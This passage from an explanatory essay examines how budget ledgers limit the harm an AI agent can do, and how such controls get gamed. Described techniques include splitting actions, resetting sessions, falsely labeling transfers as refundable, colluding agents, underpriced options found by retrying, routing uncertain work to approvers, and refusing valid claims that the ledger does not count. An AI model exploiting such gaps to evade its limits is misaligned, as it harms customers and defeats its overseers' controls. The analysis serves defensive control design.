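Limits that cover a long period are hard to set when routine work uses most of the budget. Mohammadi simulated a slow campaign of unwanted purchases across three windows, and budgets that reset in each window let through 72% of it. A single limit for the whole period, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped normal work or had no effect. Routine orders use about 85% of the budget in each window, or 255% of one window's budget over all three, so a total of 150% is too low to cover them. A limit over a long period works better when it counts something routine work seldom produces, such as payments to new suppliers.

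Some budgets reset with each session, the period in which an agent works on one task. *Bounded Agents* blocks an agent from reading confidential data and then sending it out, but in one of its tests an attacker put the read and the send in different sessions, and both went through. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. For permanent harm, such as disclosure, the retailer needs at least one total that never resets.

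### Losses that no refilling budget can limit

Suppose the retailer's agent sometimes deletes old tables from the order database. Each deletion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying live orders, which would cost $3 million, more than the $2 million loss the retailer could survive. The expected loss per deletion is $300, so a daily budget of $500 would allow one deletion every day. At that rate, the chance of ruin would be 3.6% in the first year and 31% over ten years. A smaller budget that still allowed the deletion would only make deletions less frequent.

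The retailer could instead give such risks an allowance that never refills, for example a total probability of 1%. The agent could then make 100 deletions before it had to stop for good. This limits the chance of ruin if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right, but the retailer would need about 30,000 deletions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher.

Banking regulators faced a similar problem. Banks must hold capital according to the riskiness of their loans, but the Bank for International Settlements explains that these rules assume a bank has infinitely many tiny loans, so no single default matters much. In practice, banks have failed because they lent too much to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers. Regulators therefore added a separate limit on how much a bank could lose if one borrower or connected group defaulted, which came into force in 2019 (Bank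 for International Settlements, 2022). The limit is meant to keep the largest single loss from endangering the bank, whatever the average risk of its loans.

An agent's equivalent is a prohibition that applies before the ledger processes any charge. Parkinson and colleagues include a "ceiling" of this kind, which no remaining budget or approved addition can override. For any authority whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend either a ceiling or a person's approval for each use.

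Charging the full $3 million for each deletion would also block deletions while the budget is $500. But someone who raises the budget to clear a backlog of orders may not realise that it now covers something much worse, like the table deletions that a slightly larger budget allowed in Chen's database tests. A separate prohibition would still apply after the budget was raised.

The prohibition could end if the retailer's software made a backup before each deletion and checked that the orders could be restored from it. The worst outcome might then fall from $3 million to a few hours of engineers' time, and the agent could delete old tables within its ordinary budget, as long as it had no access to the backups.

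## How budget measures get gamed

The charges in a ledger are estimates, mostly based on how agents, staff and customers behaved before anyone had a reason to care about the charges. Under a budget, an action goes ahead only if its charge is low enough, so anyone who wants the action benefits from lowering its charge, even if the harm stays the same.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law as the idea that a measure stops being reliable once someone uses it as a target.

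### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone relies on a measure in place of the real goal. The retailer's goal is to do little harm, and its measure is the total in its agent's ledger.

The regressional variant can occur without bad behaviour. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions for a month each and keeps the one with the lowest ledger total. True harm averages $1,000 a month across versions, with a standard deviation of $100, but luck and unnoticed mistakes add error to the ledger totals, with a standard deviation of $200. On average, the chosen version will have a ledger total of about $580 but a true harm of about $920, so most of its apparent advantage comes from luck and unnoticed mistakes.

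Manheim and Garrabrant say that this happens with every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about intelligent agents, compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. It considers this the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a good score. The retailer could work out the $920 in advance if it knew the size of the error, but it won't know that if many mistakes go unnoticed.

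The extremal variant appears when relying on a measure leads the agent into conditions where the measure no longer matches the expected loss. Suppose the retailer's records cover refunds of up to $50, of which 1% were mistakes, so it charges the budget 1% of each refund's value. At that rate a $2,000 refund uses $20 of the budget, and the retailer lets the agent handle furniture claims. If 10% of those claims are false because fraudsters prefer expensive goods, the expected loss on that refund is $200, ten times the charge.

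In the causal variant, the retailer breaks the link between the measure and the goal by trying to improve the measure. Suppose the retailer learns of disclosures only when customers report them. A manager who wants fewer reports has the agent immediately apologize to every worried customer, and fewer of them file a report. Reports fall by half, but the agent misdirects as many emails as before. The manager may believe that the problem is shrinking.

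In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. A customer who discovers that coupons of up to $10 don't count against the agent's budget can ask for one every day. An incentive can also turn people into adversaries. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the retailer paid its staff a bonus for low ledger totals, they might do risky jobs under their own logins, where no ledger would record them.

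How much damage this does depends on how wrong the measure can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when that distribution has a long tail, meaning that enormous gaps occasionally occur. A refund can't lose the retailer more than its face value, so the gap is limited. Losses from disclosures have a very long tail, which suggests that the retailer should worry more about agents seeking out disclosures that use little of the budget than about them doing the same with refunds.

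### What the agent, the staff and attackers can change

An agent can exploit wrong charges without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose there are ten ways to settle a complaint, each with a true expected loss of $100, but the ledger's charges for them range from $50 to $150. When the budget has $60 left, the software approves only options priced at least 40% too low. An agent that tries another option after each refusal will find them, so a nearly empty budget selects for options that the ledger has underpriced.

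The retailer's staff have more control. They write the tool descriptions, choose the thresholds and may be able to change the charges. Most of them want to get work done, and a limit that interrupts it looks like an obstacle.

An outside attacker can't normally change these settings, but can open several customer accounts or hide instructions in text that the agent reads. The attacker may want money or data, or may only want to cause a denial of service by using up the allowance so that the agent stops serving anyone. Mohammadi warns that a budget can turn an attempted theft into a denial of service, because an attacker can reserve allowance and hold it.

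These differences affect which defence the retailer chooses, because software that prevents the agent from changing the charges does not stop a manager from lowering them.

### Splitting one action into many

Any rule that treats small actions more leniently gives people a reason to keep their actions small. In US federal purchasing, for example, officials can use a simpler procedure for contracts below a threshold, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found an unusually large number of contracts just below the threshold and a sudden drop just above it.

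Officials mostly made purchases smaller or gave them up altogether, rather than splitting them. Raising the threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million. Contracts that went through the stricter procedure also turned out worse on measures such as delays and cost overruns. Carril estimates that the extra rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract and that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000.

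*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts clustered below the thresholds, and the manipulated ones were three times as likely to go to firms that can hide their owners.

*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes two tactics that both produce a cluster of contracts just below a threshold. In Colombia, officials estimate a contract's value themselves, and the estimate determines which kind of auction they must hold. Some lower the estimate (shifting), and others divide the purchase (splitting). At the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, shifting was more common and did almost no harm, and the government paid less in the end. At the higher threshold, splitting seemed to be the main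 tactic.

If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $100, it may find many refunds of $95 to $100. Some customers with a $105 claim will have accepted $99 to avoid waiting. Others will have received $300 in three parts. To find the split refunds, the retailer can look for several refunds to the same customer for the same order within a few days. Many $99 refunds with no sign of splitting may mean that approvals take too long.

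Chen proves that splitting saves nothing if the ledger charges each action for the difference it makes to one running total. Let E₀ be the exposure at the start, such as the dollars of unreviewed refunds so far, and E₁ to Eₙ the exposure after each action. Let Φ be a function that gives the total charge for any level of exposure, starting at zero and never falling. Then:

first charge = Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)

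second charge = Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁), and so on, up to Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)

sum of charges = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀)

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total depends only on the starting and ending exposure.

Suppose a customer's first $100 of refunds is free and the ledger charges the rest in full. A single $300 refund is then charged $200, and so are three $100 refunds, at $0, $100 and $100. If the ledger instead exempted the first $100 of each refund, the three small refunds would be free.

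The proof covers only exposure that the ledger adds together, within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one company, one time window and one category of action. It assumes that the ledger updates the exposure before it prices the next action. It fails if the customer can start again from zero, for example by:

- opening a new session, if the ledger keeps a separate total for each session
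- using three accounts, or having friends ask on her behalf
- getting the agent to call one payment a refund and the next a goodwill credit
- waiting for the window to reset

In the example, each fresh start is worth $100 to her. Chen proposes drawing the boundary more widely by adding up accounts under common control, using rolling windows and linking similar categories. Adding up accounts still requires someone to discover that three of them belong to one person.

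An agent can also gain from splitting if the harm depends on the order of events. An agent that reads a customer's record and then emails a stranger may disclose the record, but if it sends the email first, that email can't disclose what the agent hasn't read. Both sequences contain one read and one email, so a measure based only on those totals would give them the same value.

In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders below the $50,000 cap. With only individual caps, the full amount went through, and the company's losses reached 3.9 times its tolerance. With a shared ledger, the agents moved $459,000, however finely they split the total, and losses stayed within the tolerance.

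The attack was still serious because, at the ledger's usual charge of 52% of an order's value, $459,000 uses about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and leaves almost nothing for real orders. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the attackers' total to $200,000. Losses also stayed within the tolerance when 40 agents colluded, but together they could still use up the whole budget.

### Cheaper labels and harms without a price

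False labels did much more damage in the simulation than splitting did. A ledger that charges less for refundable payments than for final ones lets agents do more business within the same limit. When the colluding agents could label their final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The ledger enforced its limit correctly throughout, but the false labels made the charges too low.

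Labels are worth having only where types of payment differ. In Mohammadi's tests, charging by type allowed 1.7 times as much business as the best shared cap that ignored type, but only 1.2 times as much when the types were similar. If the retailer loses about the same amount on a bad voucher as on a bad refund, it could charge both at one rate. This would give up little useful work and remove an opportunity to cheat.

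Staff can mislabel actions more easily than agents can. Someone registering a new tool for the retailer's agent has to say whether its effects are reversible. Labeling them "reversible" lowers the charge against the agent's budget and leads to fewer complaints from customer service, and staff can usually find some argument for that label. For example, a store credit is reversible until the customer spends it, but that may be only ten minutes later.

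An accurate label can still hide harm if the budget doesn't count the kind of action it names. For example, when a retailer's agent refuses a valid refund claim, the refund ledger records nothing. If the agent refused 100 valid claims of $40 each, customers would lose $4,000 and the retailer's figures would improve. The retailer can look for this by checking a sample of refusals and counting how many customers ask their bank to reverse a payment.

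Human approval can become another uncounted category. If the ledger omits approved actions, the easiest way for an agent to keep its total low is to send everything uncertain to a busy approver. Any resulting harm is then missing from the agent's account, even when the approver clicks yes without reading. Mohammadi's design counts approved actions against a separate allowance, so they are recorded and have their own limit.

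### Changing the model that sets the charge

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee, describes the largest known failure of this kind. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days in a row.

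The bank temporarily raised its overall limit because it expected a new model to lower the office's value-at-risk. It adopted the model at the end of the month, and the figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were no safer. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

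The bank's own review found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the volatility it measured. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

It isn't clear that anyone set out to cheat. The office had been working on the new model before January, and its staff thought the old one overstated their risk. But after the breach they urgently needed a lower number, and people check a number less carefully when it is the one they want. A risk manager called another of the bank's estimates "garbage", though it had put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, close to what the portfolio went on to lose.

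A retailer whose agent keeps running out of budget will be tempted in the same way. Its charges really may be too high, so a ban on revising them would be a mistake. It could instead price last month's actions under both models and rescale the limit:

new limit = old limit × (total under the new model ÷ total under the old model).

At JPMorgan, this rescaling would have halved the office's limit along with its measured risk, leaving the office as far over the limit as before. If the old charges were too high, the rescaled limit will still be too tight, but the board can then loosen it openly. The formula can't correct a model that has become wrong about new kinds of action, since last month's actions may include none of them.

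### Spending the allowance because it is there

Many American federal agencies must spend their money by 30 September or return it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined 14.6 million federal purchases made from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies did 8.7% of the fiscal year's purchasing in its last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

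The late spending was also worse. Among 686 large information technology projects, those that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. Liebman and Mahoney explain that even a careful agency holds some money back for emergencies when it doesn't know what it will need. If no emergencies occur, it spends that money on whatever is available, because the money is worth nothing to it after the year ends. An agency may also fear that unspent money will look like a sign that it needs less next year.

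An AI agent has no such fear unless its instructions or training create it, but the people who run the agent might. If the retailer's chief executive lowers the refund limit after every quiet month, the head of customer service will want the agent to approve doubtful claims in the last week of the month. A limit based on past use has the same weakness. It can also reward an agent for pushing against the limit, as in RATION, which raises a threshold by half after each pause.

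The Department of Justice may carry over unspent technology money, and its technology purchases showed no year-end spike or drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney point out that this is one agency with few contracts. In their simulation, letting agencies carry money over was worth up to 13% of the budget, and a three-month grace period achieved almost three-quarters of that gain. Neither policy works if Congress cuts the next budget by the amount carried over.

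Carrying over unused allowance is riskier for a harm budget, because a fault could make the agent pay out a month of saved daily allowances in one morning. It would be safer to let unused allowance expire and promise not to cut the limit because of low use. Unspent refund money isn't wasted as long as customers with valid claims got their refunds.

### What the remedies leave open

The simulation's results on false labels are a good reason not to let the agent decide how much each action counts against its budget. In Mohammadi's design, a registry outside the agent sets the type of each action, so the agent can request a non-refundable transfer but can't label it refundable. The agent's identity should also come from outside, as in Malhotra's system at Anthropic, where a separate program attaches it to every request.

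This shifts trust to whoever writes the tool descriptions, maintains the registry and supplies the prices. An attacker who can alter any of these can alter the charge. A stamped identity stops an agent from renaming itself to get a new budget, but it doesn't reveal that three customers are the same person.

Charging unregistered actions at the highest rate they might deserve means an agent gains nothing by inventing one. This rule doesn't help when a registered action is in the wrong class. It also lets attackers disrupt the system, because if the highest charge is $500, one request for an unregistered action could use the retailer's whole allowance for the day. And it puts pressure on staff to register new tools quickly, when they know least about them.

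Audits compare the charges with what happened. For payments, Mohammadi relies on settlement receipts, which show how much money came back. Disclosures have no receipts, so a person has to check them. Suppose the security officer reads 300 of the agent's disclosures each month. At an error rate of one in 200, she would expect to find 1.5 mistakes, and at twice that rate, three. That difference is too small to notice in a month. Over a year she would expect 18 or 36, and could tell the two rates apart. For losses that occur once in 10,000 actions, no practical audit would help.

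The audit should cover a random sample of disclosures, including actions that the ledger treated as free. Otherwise it will cover only harms that someone has already thought to charge for. The people who set the charges shouldn't choose the sample, and ideally shouldn't know which actions are in it.

The last remedy is to keep the ledger's total out of training and bonuses. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Training an agent to earn low charges would search for underpriced actions far more thoroughly than a customer could. Manheim and Garrabrant expect these effects to grow with the power of the optimiser, so they consider them especially important for AI.

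But a retailer that never trains its agent on the ledger may still compare 20 versions and keep the one with the lowest total, which applies the same pressure as training, though more weakly. It could choose a version using one set of measurements, such as the ledger, and then estimate that version's true harm from a fresh audit. Bonuses are harder to separate from the budget. Even if no bonus mentions the ledger, the chief executive will judge the head of customer service on how quickly customers get their money, and every charge that is too high slows her down. She is well placed to notice such charges and should be able to challenge them, but someone else should decide whether to change them.
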